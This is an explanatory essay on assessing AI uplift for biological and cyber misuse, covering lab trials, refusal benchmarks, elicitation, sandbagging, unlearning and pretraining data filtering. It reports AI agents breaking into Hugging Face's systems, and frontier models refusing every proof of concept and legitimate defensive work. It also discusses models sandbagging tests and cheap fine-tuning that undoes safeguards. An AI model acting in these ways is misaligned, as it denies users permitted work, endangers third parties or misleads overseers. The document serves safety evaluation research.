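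CSIS makes a similar point with the image of a ladder. A novice, a trained expert and a state programme each start with different rungs in place, so the rungs a model adds bring them to different heights. According to a University of Cambridge analysis, AI may help more at some stages of weapons development than at others, and the move to physical work is a bottleneck. Forecasters seem to expect the later steps to keep much of any gain from adding to the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift.

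### Tacit knowledge and information hazards

The skill factor is the most disputed. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can't fully put into words, and they usually pick it up by working beside someone who has it. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of moving liquid with a pipette. The result depends on the angle of the tip, the speed of the hand, the thickness of the liquid and the humidity. Students sometimes need more than fifty attempts.

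Much of the evidence that this matters for weapons comes from the history of state programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Soviet institute sent detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't produce it until scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the whole effort took five. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says she learned what holds programmes back through an oral history of the American and Soviet efforts.

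She distinguishes an individual's personal skill from a team's communal knowledge, which tends to disappear when the team breaks up, and from an organisation's habits. A chatbot could at best help with part of the personal skill. She also argues that a user without basic training can't tell good advice from bad. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center takes the opposite view, that language models can already substitute for some knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. The historical cases may not settle this, because they concern production by large state programmes, and someone with smaller aims might need less.

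The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He separates data hazards, where the danger lies in specific details such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough. He also describes attention hazards, where the information is already available but drawing attention to it shows people which part matters. The need for tacit knowledge protects somewhat against data hazards, because the details alone don't get a novice very far. It protects much less against idea hazards, since a skilled team may need only the idea.

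### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and nobody to ask.

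The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference isn't statistically significant, and nine successes are too few to detect any but a large difference. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

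The other results, though, slightly favor the group with language models. It did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access may have had no effect or even reduced the chance of success. But the interval makes a tenfold uplift from those models very unlikely for people like these participants.

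One explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. The cell-growing task fits this poorly, because experts had expected it to depend on hands-on training, yet more than half of the people without models succeeded. The DNA task seemed to fit better, because the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants with models who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested several DNA pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 41% of those succeeded, about twice the 21% suggested by the original count.

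The models' bad advice accounts for some of the failures that looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts, so a new trial might find more uplift. But 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed, and better advice on which pieces to use wouldn't have helped them.

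### What the trial leaves open

The result comes from models that developers have since replaced. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to a co-author of the study writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The trial also covered only novices. It was easier than real misuse in some ways, because the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real misuser would have to find, and participants did the tasks separately without joining them into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues say that their estimate may not be appropriate as a measure of the worst case.

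Tests of written or computer-based work can give quite different results. CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus when they had a frontier model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds on written questions and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds on longer computer tasks. Scale AI reports that the differences between this study's conditions were largest on the longer, more complex tasks, and concludes that a model's capability alone doesn't determine risk. These studies measure what people can plan or compute, and the trial shows that such gains may be much smaller in laboratory work.

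Developers can't wait for this evidence before they release a model. Several decide in advance which levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, require stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution in biology with GPT-5 that August. Participants in the trial had access to both models, but the weak average result doesn't show that the precautions were mistaken, because the trial measured ordinary volunteers and a threshold concerns what the most capable misusers might achieve. METR also points out that safeguards take months to build, so a developer that starts only after a trial has found a large uplift will have them too late.

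### When one skill serves attack and defence

Cyber operations have fewer steps between knowledge and harm, because a program needs no laboratory and an AI agent can run it. It is also harder to say which knowledge is dangerous, because attackers and defenders both have to understand a flaw, whether to use it or to repair it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Frontier models then refused to help Hugging Face with important defensive work, so it turned to open-weight models instead.

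Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), who recount this episode in *CyberDualEval*, try to measure how much effort an answer would save a misuser. They collected 430 known software flaws and turned each into three requests. The first is to analyse the code and explain the flaw, which they always count as safe. The second is to write a "proof of concept", a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, and its risk varies from case to case. The third is to write a working attack, which they always count as risky.

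Three security experts scored each proof of concept from 1 to 4 based on how much work would remain between a correct answer and actual misuse. A proof of concept scored 1 only shows that someone can trigger the flaw. One scored 2 gives an attacker limited control, a 3 provides a general tool for attack, and a 4 provides almost everything needed to do the damage. Saebo and colleagues count 1 and 2 as safe in their main analysis. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, but their scores fell on the same side of this safe cutoff in 82.4% of cases.

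To check that the scores reflect saved effort, Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models a working demonstration and asked them to turn it into an attack. With demonstrations scored 4, DeepSeek's successes rose from 15 of 27 tasks to 26, and those of Xiaomi's MiMo rose from 21 to 26. With demonstrations scored 3, DeepSeek's rose from 14 of 24 to 17 and MiMo's from 11 to 18. DeepSeek's gain at a score of 3 is small enough to be chance, but both models used far fewer tokens when they had a demonstration scored 3 or 4. The attacker in this check was an AI agent, so a human might save a different amount of effort.

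They then tested how ten models respond to the requests. To be useful and safe, a model has to comply with safe requests and refuse risky ones, which they combine as

$$\text{refusal quality} = \text{correct compliance} + \text{correct refusal} - 1$$

A rule that allows every analysis and refuses everything else would score 0.733 without looking at any demonstrations, and no model beat it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, scoring 0.724 by behaving almost exactly like that rule. Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept, safe or risky. The three open-weight models hardly refused anything and successfully completed 59–64% of the risky tasks that Saebo and colleagues could check.

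Of the closed models' 5,614 recorded refusals, 99.5% came from filters or fallbacks that the provider runs around the model. A downloaded copy of the weights doesn't include these safeguards, so a hosted version's refusal rate would be a poor measure of the risk of an open release.

### Why evaluators bring out dangerous abilities

When a model does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have refused or received a poor prompt. Someone else might later get past the refusal or find a better prompt. Evaluators therefore try to elicit the ability themselves, under controlled conditions, before a misuser does.

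*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test models both before and after adding safeguards. Its example uses two models that are now old, GPT-4o and o1, which both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When Bowen and colleagues rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with fewer than 15%. Testing only knowledge would have made the two models look equally risky, while testing only refusals would not have shown how much depended on o1's safeguards holding and on nobody stealing its weights and retraining it.

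A harmless example of underestimation comes from drug discovery and genomics. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records from real laboratory projects up to the moment of a decision, asked what to do next, and graded the answers against 20–22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. But one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed and hadn't applied it. In a test for danger, an evaluator who skipped the hints would have underestimated the agents' ability. The benchmark comes from a company's own preprint and has only 20 tasks, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

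Hints are a mild form of elicitation. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argued that developers should also fine-tune a model on the dangerous task and test the result. Only OpenAI had committed to this at the time, and the post found little public evidence that it had followed through. One reader who had worked on dangerous-capability tests since 2022 recalled thinking then that they would be worse than useless without fine-tuning. Another objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because people keep building better tools around it.

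### When a failed attempt bounds the risk

If elicitation succeeds, the evaluator knows that the model can do the task. A failure shows only that one team didn't succeed with one set of methods. An evaluator has to defend several further claims to treat that failure as an upper limit on the risk.

The test task must be no harder than the real one in the respects that matter, so that a model that fails the test would also fail at the harmful task. If the model must answer unaided in the test but a misuser would have search tools, failure on the test proves little. The testers must also have at least as much skill, time and money as the misusers they stand in for. A hundred full-time specialists may well meet that standard when the misusers are a few amateurs, each working alone with a hosted model.

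Evaluators can't match everyone who might download open weights over the following years and use methods that nobody has invented yet. A developer that hosts its model can repeat the tests as methods improve and tighten the safeguards if the results get worse. METR suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year to do this, but only for releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. An open release doesn't meet this condition, so its safety margin has to allow for future elicitation from the start.

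A model might also deliberately perform below its ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning can remove this if the model also sandbags on the training tasks, if the graders can recognise a better answer, and if the training then changes the behaviour. Any of these conditions can fail. If there are only ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing, a model that sandbags on just one may never be trained against it. On tasks where the model is better than its graders, human demonstrations may teach it a worse method than its own. Experiments with password-locked models support the use of fine-tuning, but the experimenters knew how well each model could perform, and an evaluator testing an unknown model does not.

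The novice trial does not provide this kind of bound, because its result depends on both what the models could do and how well the participants elicited it, which many did not do very well. The trial is therefore a better estimate of what ordinary novices achieve than of what a model makes possible.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge without spreading it

An exam on how to make a weapon would itself be an information hazard, especially with the answers attached. Evaluators therefore often use proxy questions, which cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but not itself dangerous. The best-known set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security. The chemistry questions in the test by Bowen and colleagues came from this set and were harmless enough not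 to trigger the models' safety filters.

The reasoning behind a proxy is that people and models rarely know the dangerous details of a subject without knowing much of the related material. A low score is therefore some evidence that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, unless someone has trained it specifically to do badly on such questions. A high score is harder to interpret because students and doctors also learn the related material, and a model may know it without knowing the dangerous details.

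Multiple-choice questions also test recognition more than production, and a model's abilities at the two can differ greatly, as the experiments on hidden knowledge showed. Saebo and colleagues describe WMDP as a proxy for knowledge risk, not a test of operational ability. WMDP also does not test whether a user can apply an answer. Even tests that use laboratory data can be unrealistically tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that benchmarks built from charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday work.

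The alternative is to write more realistic questions and keep them private, publishing only the scores. Privacy limits the information hazard, including the attention hazard of showing which problems experts consider important. It also keeps the questions out of training data, so a model can't do well by memorising them. Reilly and colleagues use held-out tasks for this second reason, with laboratory records that are unlikely to be on the open internet. But outsiders can't check whether private questions are good or the answer key is right.

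Until recently, evaluators could use such tests to rule out danger, because models did worse on them than experts. That no longer works in biology. In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Once a model passes the test, evaluators can't judge from its score how close it is to being dangerous, so they need trials with people. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test, and took four people more than a year. Evaluators are therefore unlikely to run one for every new model.

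### Could reading replace eliciting?

If researchers could read dangerous knowledge from a model's activations, they wouldn't have to make the model produce anything dangerous. A probe could rank possible answers to a dangerous question, as in the hidden-knowledge experiments. A refusal wouldn't prevent this, because the probe scores the model's activations rather than its reply.

Researchers have tried the parts of such a test on harmless material. Mallen and colleagues' results with "quirky" models offer some hope against sandbagging. But the probe did less well on questions harder than its training examples, and the hardest questions matter most in a test for danger.

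A probe might also detect answers that the model never writes, and so overstate what a misuser could get. Or it might miss some of what the model knows, so a low score wouldn't rule out danger. The evaluators would still need the correct answers to the dangerous questions to grade the probe, so this method doesn't remove the information hazard either.

A more modest use of probes, as a check on elicitation, seems realistic. If a probe separates right from wrong answers much better than the model's own outputs do, evaluators have reason to think their elicitation has fallen short and to try fine-tuning. This works for questions with short answers. But for a task such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, evaluators can't score the result until the model has attempted it, so they still have to elicit the attempt.

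## Whether dangerous knowledge can be separated from harmless knowledge

A downloaded copy of a model doesn't include the provider's filters, so it would be safer if the weights held no dangerous knowledge. It is difficult to remove that knowledge without also losing useful knowledge, and researchers can measure how well a given method does this.

They start by naming a forget domain, on which they want the model's performance to fall, and a retain domain, on which it should stay the same. Suppose a developer wants a model that knows nothing about chess. Chess is the forget domain and everything else is the retain domain. Draughts is the part to watch, because it is closest to what the developer wants to remove. The researchers then compare the altered model $\theta'$ with an ordinary model $\theta$ trained on everything:

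$$\Delta_F = L_F(\theta') - L_F(\theta), \qquad \Delta_R = L_R(\theta') - L_R(\theta)$$

Here $L_F$ is the average loss on new text from the forget domain, and $L_R$ is the average loss on new text from the retain domain. They also measure the model's tamper resistance as $C$, the amount of further training needed to bring $L_F(\theta')$ back down to $L_F(\theta)$.

A method separates the two kinds of knowledge if $\Delta_F$ is large, $\Delta_R$ is close to zero, and $C$ is beyond a misuser's resources. A model with random damage fails the second condition, because it does badly at everything, not only chess. A model that has only learned to suppress its chess skill meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because a little training restores the skill. A measured $C$ is only the lowest value anyone has found so far, so the true value may be lower.

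Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert them into amounts of training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) measures how far through its training the ordinary model was when it had the same loss as the altered model. A compute ratio of 0.6 on chess means the altered model predicts chess text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Ideally, the ratio would be 0 on the forget domain and at least 1 on the retain domain.

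### Suppressing knowledge after training

Unlearning starts from a finished model and trains it to do badly on the forget domain. A well-known method, RMU, came from the team behind WMDP, the proxy test for hazardous knowledge. It works on the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and lowers

$$\|h_{\theta'}(x_F) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h_{\theta'}(x_R) - h_{\theta}(x_R)\|^2$$

where $x_F$ is forget text, $x_R$ is retain text, and $u$ is a random direction. The first term pushes the activations for forget text towards a vector that means nothing, and the second holds the activations for retain text where they were. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ set how strongly each term pulls.

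Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used RMU to suppress medical knowledge and compared the result with models whose training data had been filtered to contain little medical text. The RMU model had a much higher loss on medical text, so unlearning would have looked better on $\Delta_F$ alone. But its loss fell steeply almost as soon as they fine-tuned it on medical articles. At 1.8 billion parameters, the most thoroughly filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match an ordinary model. Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning also undid most of the effect of another unlearning method, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens on forget text.

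The usual explanation is that unlearning changes how the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place. Fine-tuning then needs to add only a few bits of information, as in the elicitation cases where excess description length was small. It should need to add more to a model that never had the knowledge, because it has to teach the knowledge itself.

### Leaving the knowledge out

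The most direct way to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge is to filter its pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for the biology covered by WMDP. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, screened the rest and removed those it classified as being about this biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

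They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered data. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document with two or more key terms, about 8% of the main training set. This surely removed a lot of harmless biology, but they preferred that to missing dangerous material.

Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues kept only questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on reading comprehension, everyday physical reasoning and general knowledge outside biology.

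The filtered models also resisted retraining for much longer. Fine-tuning had undone earlier safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps, often sooner. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text from the forget domain. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid circuit-breaking, one of the safeguards added after pretraining.

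But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a single run of that length would cost only about 50 dollars in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They think good training data may be the real obstacle. WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would take more expertise. That argument fails for any subject whose literature is public and easy to gather.

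They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with deliberately false biology, but the filtered models' scores often went up. The documents can hardly have taught the models correct facts. Perhaps they made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better. If so, some of what looks like restored knowledge in other experiments may also be better guessing.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit-breaking reduced this ability, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than filtering alone, but no combination they tested withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone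 who already has the passage could simply read it, so the model adds little uplift. That seems right when the answer is a sentence in the abstract, but it is less convincing when the passage is long and technical and the reader is a novice, since language models are very good at explaining hard texts.

Rathi and Radford studied how the effects of filtering change as models grow. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine and tried to keep biology, in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They also filtered individual tokens. A news report about a hospital might contain one sentence on how to treat a fracture, which a token filter can hide while keeping the rest, whereas a document filter has to keep or discard the whole report. In their strongest version, they replace each medical token with a placeholder, which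 training skips.

To label tokens as medical or not, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. They selected about 600 features with medical descriptions, then marked as medical any token that strongly activated several of them, along with the neighbouring words. They used these labels to train a small probe that needed little enough compute to run over the whole training set. The autoencoder, a tool for reading one model, helped keep medical knowledge out of another, and its labels only had to be mostly correct.

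Filtering worked better at larger sizes. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so the difference in loss is smaller than the 7,000 figure suggests. If loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$ (an invented but typical exponent), a 7,000-fold reduction in computation would raise it by about 56%. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They did slightly worse in biology, which borders on medicine, and not measurably worse in other subjects.

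Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and offered a plausible explanation. A small model gets better at medical text mostly by learning ordinary English, which it can also learn from other text. A large model has already made those gains, so more of its further improvement depends on training on medical text.

### Confining a subject to parts that can be deleted

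Filtering produces a single model that lacks the filtered knowledge. A developer who also wants a version with that knowledge for hospitals has to train a second model, and one who wants five combinations of subjects has to train five. Filtering also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

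Localisation tries to solve both problems by steering what the model learns about a subject into a known set of parameters. Cloud and colleagues proposed a way of doing this in 2024, called gradient routing, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, took it up as a means of removing capabilities from language models. Roland and colleagues' version adds small modules next to the main block in each layer, one module per sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

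$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main block, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off.

When a batch of virology papers comes up in training, the main block and the virology module both process it. Training always updates the module but updates the rest of the network only sometimes (half the time in the main experiment), so the module learns most of what is specific to virology. On ordinary text, training updates the main network and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the network learns to work with or without one. After training, the developer sets $m_i$ to 0 for each subject that a given user shouldn't have access to. With four modules, one training run yields 16 possible combinations.

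Roland and colleagues tested this on virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. In a model of 800 million parameters, switching modules off came close to the results of separately filtered models on all three measures, with a fifth of the training compute. When half of the data had no labels, it did better than filtering, with a compute ratio on the forget subjects of 0.60 against 0.85. A filter treats an unlabelled virology paper as ordinary text, whereas in a model with modules the paper mostly changes the virology module, apparently because that module already responds to such text.

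A ratio of 0.60 is still far from zero. As with Rathi and Radford's models, much of what it takes to predict a virology paper is general knowledge of language and science. The test of tamper resistance was also mild, with about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than *Deep Ignorance* used. Roland and colleagues expect more training to restore part of the ability even in filtered models. They also don't know whether the separation survives post-training. A module protects an open release only if the developer deletes it from the published files, since anyone who has the files could otherwise set $m_i$ back to 1.

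### A test on viral proteins

Developers of open biology models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a large genome model, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out many viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Black and colleagues showed in 2025 that further training could improve some of the abilities that Evo 2's developers had tried to withhold. But nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so the result doesn't show how much the filter had weakened those abilities or how much of that loss the further training reversed.

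Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training both versions themselves. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The forget domain was all viral proteins, and the retain domain was all other proteins. Their main filter removed about 435,000 viral sequences, less than 1% of the data. A stricter filter also removed non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, bringing the total removed to 4.8% of the data. Two narrower filters removed only proteins from certain groups of viruses.

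The researchers tested the models on three tasks. The first was the training task itself, measured by the loss on hidden amino acids. In the second, the model ranked mutations of a protein by the probability it assigned to each changed sequence, and the researchers compared this ranking with laboratory measurements using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the third, they trained a probe on the model's attention patterns to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

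| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins (nats) | Change in rank correlation, viral mutations | Computing cost of restoring the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | about $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | about $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | $47 to $79 |

The two middle columns compare the main filter with no filter. The costs are for the stricter filter, on a group of proteins that was slow to recover, and the smaller ones are converted from computing operations at the rates that Maiwald and colleagues use. (A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms. A rise of 0.173 nats means that the model gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability on average.)

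The filter barely affected the small models but affected the large ones a fair amount. The declines in mutation prediction are statistically significant only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The filter hardly affected performance on non-viral proteins, where loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size and mutation prediction improved with size as much as it did without the filter. At 3 billion parameters, contact prediction became 2.8 percentage points less precise for viral proteins and slightly more precise for non-viral ones. This is a good separation by the first two measures, $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_R$.

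Filtering fails because further training can inexpensively restore what was withheld. Continued training on the withheld viral proteins brought the largest model back to the unfiltered model's loss for 47 to 79 dollars. Its average performance at ranking viral mutations recovered sooner, for roughly 16 to 24 dollars at the same rates. The whole restoration took at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of what the model had seen in pretraining. It slightly harmed the model on the retain domain, but by far less than it helped on viral proteins. The dollar figures exclude the work of finding suitable sequences, but most protein data is public.

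Restoration took more tokens in larger models, which gives some hope for much larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues found that the number of tokens also grew as a share of the pretraining data, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that this share shrank with size in language models. This may be partly because the protein models were all trained on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more, so the same number of restoration tokens was a smaller share.

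Filtering harmed performance much more on some virus families than on others. Among families with enough test sequences, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the total rise in loss in the largest model. The rank correlation for their mutations fell by 0.342 across six laboratory data sets. For two other families, with nine and five data sets, it fell by only 0.018 and 0.010. These drops may be small because the model learned enough from other proteins to do without the removed ones, or because it never learned these families well in the first place.

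The evidence for weak learning is fairly direct. The unfiltered model predicted retroviruses better than any other family, by a wide margin. Across 30 families, filtering tended to harm predictions more for families that had a lower loss beforehand, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 in the two largest models. Maiwald and colleagues measured the starting loss on one half of each family's sequences and the damage on the other half, so chance errors in a shared sample can't have produced the correlation. ESM-2 models are also known to perform rather poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models.

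Transfer from other proteins also plays some part. The stricter filter, which also removed non-viral relatives, raised the largest model's loss on viral proteins by a further 0.086 nats, half as much again as the main filter, so the model must have been learning something about viruses from those relatives. Filtering also hurt predictions of how well a viral protein functions more than predictions of whether it stays stable, which makes sense if the rules of stability are much the same in all proteins. But when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the damage was largely limited to those families, so the models don't seem to have transferred much from one viral family to another.

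Weak learning looks like the better explanation for most of the families that lost little. But a correlation of 0.5 leaves much of the variation unexplained. It also concerns the loss on hidden amino acids, and the five to nine data sets per family are too few to settle the matter for mutations. If the model had learned little, a better model would have more to lose, and the same filter would become more useful. But the ability would remain however thoroughly a developer removed the viral data if the model relied on transfer. Each model was trained only once, and none of the tasks measures danger, so the study doesn't show how much risk the filter removed, even before anyone restored the knowledge.

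### Facts that are harmless one at a time

All these methods need someone to identify the text that contains the dangerous knowledge, but in the hardest case no single text contains it. Suppose a magician makes a coin follow his hand across a table by using a coin with a steel core and wearing a ring with a magnet in it. A mint's website says that some coins have steel cores, a jeweller's catalogue lists magnetic rings, and every school physics book explains that magnets attract steel. A classifier that checks these documents one by one would flag none of them, because none reveals the trick, but a model trained on all three can work it out.

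The developer could still break the chain by removing one of the three facts, ideally the one whose loss does the least damage to the retain domain. Removing the fact about magnetic rings would do little damage, but a model that doesn't know about magnets is useless for physics. Such knowledge is separable if every chain contains at least one dispensable fact, and entangled if some chain consists entirely of facts that people need. The developer also has to know the chains in advance. Thirty harmless facts can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and no one can check every combination in a subject with millions of facts.

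General skill creates a similar problem even for a single fact. If a filter removed every sentence that states the product of 17 and 24, a model that can multiply would still answer 408. But if the filter removed the name of a stranger's husband, the model couldn't work it out. Filtering should therefore work well for facts that a model can learn only by reading them, and badly for conclusions that it can derive.

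O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and propensities such as writing abusively, which don't depend on any particular fact. Other researchers had trained models with less toxic text and found that some became easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can protect only against problems that depend on precise knowledge.

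There is some evidence that models can rebuild what a filter removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French even though its developers trained it on English documents, evidently from French phrases quoted in the text. Finer filtering might have caught those phrases, so the protein study comes closer to showing true rebuilding. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in *non-viral* proteins only. Its rank correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. On a separate set of viral proteins, it closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead. Still, a developer who had filtered out every viral protein and published only the score from before fine-tuning would have underestimated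 what the model could do after harmless training.

Dangerous knowledge is probably harder to separate in cyber security. The model from Roland and colleagues was bad at predicting security papers when its security module was off, but the main network had still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. They measured only the loss on text. They didn't test whether the model had become worse at finding flaws in programs, which is largely a matter of understanding code. Roland and colleagues say that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. None of these experiments tests how much overlap would make it impossible.

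One could look for entanglement by filtering the training data more and more strictly and plotting the loss on the forget domain against the loss on the retain domain. Rathi and Radford did this with medicine as the forget domain and biology as the retain domain, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They could raise the medical loss a lot with only a modest rise in the biology loss, and for the same rise in medical loss, token filtering raised the biology loss less than document filtering did. If two subjects were entangled, any rise in the forget loss would come with a similar rise in the retain loss. But this test would only detect entanglement that shows up in a model's predictions of text, and a model might put the magician's three facts together only when somebody asked how the trick works.

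The good results on scale don't settle the hard case either. The largest model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, and none of the models had learned to reason at length. Such models are the least able to work out a missing fact from the facts they kept. Rathi and Radford accept that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through a filter or from search results. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give a monitor more chances to notice. Such a monitor exists only where a developer hosts the model.

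### What defenders lose

The people who most need dangerous knowledge are often those working against the danger. A vaccine developer needs much of the same virology as someone who would misuse it, so a model that predicts viral mutations poorly is less useful to both.

A model might also need some knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no noticeable rise in other refusals. The model with document filtering refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model with token removal learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which doesn't require knowing any medicine.

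But the filtered model couldn't make distinctions within medicine. Probes on the filtered models were poor at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Such a model can refuse all medical questions, but it can't reliably answer a parent who asks about a fever while refusing someone with a harmful purpose. It would also be a poor choice for reviewing other models' answers, grading tests of dangerous knowledge, or deciding which documents to filter next. Rathi and Radford's filter depended on larger models with extensive medical knowledge. Developers therefore have to keep a knowledgeable model to produce filtered ones, and for the most capable models there may be no better-informed model to do the labelling.

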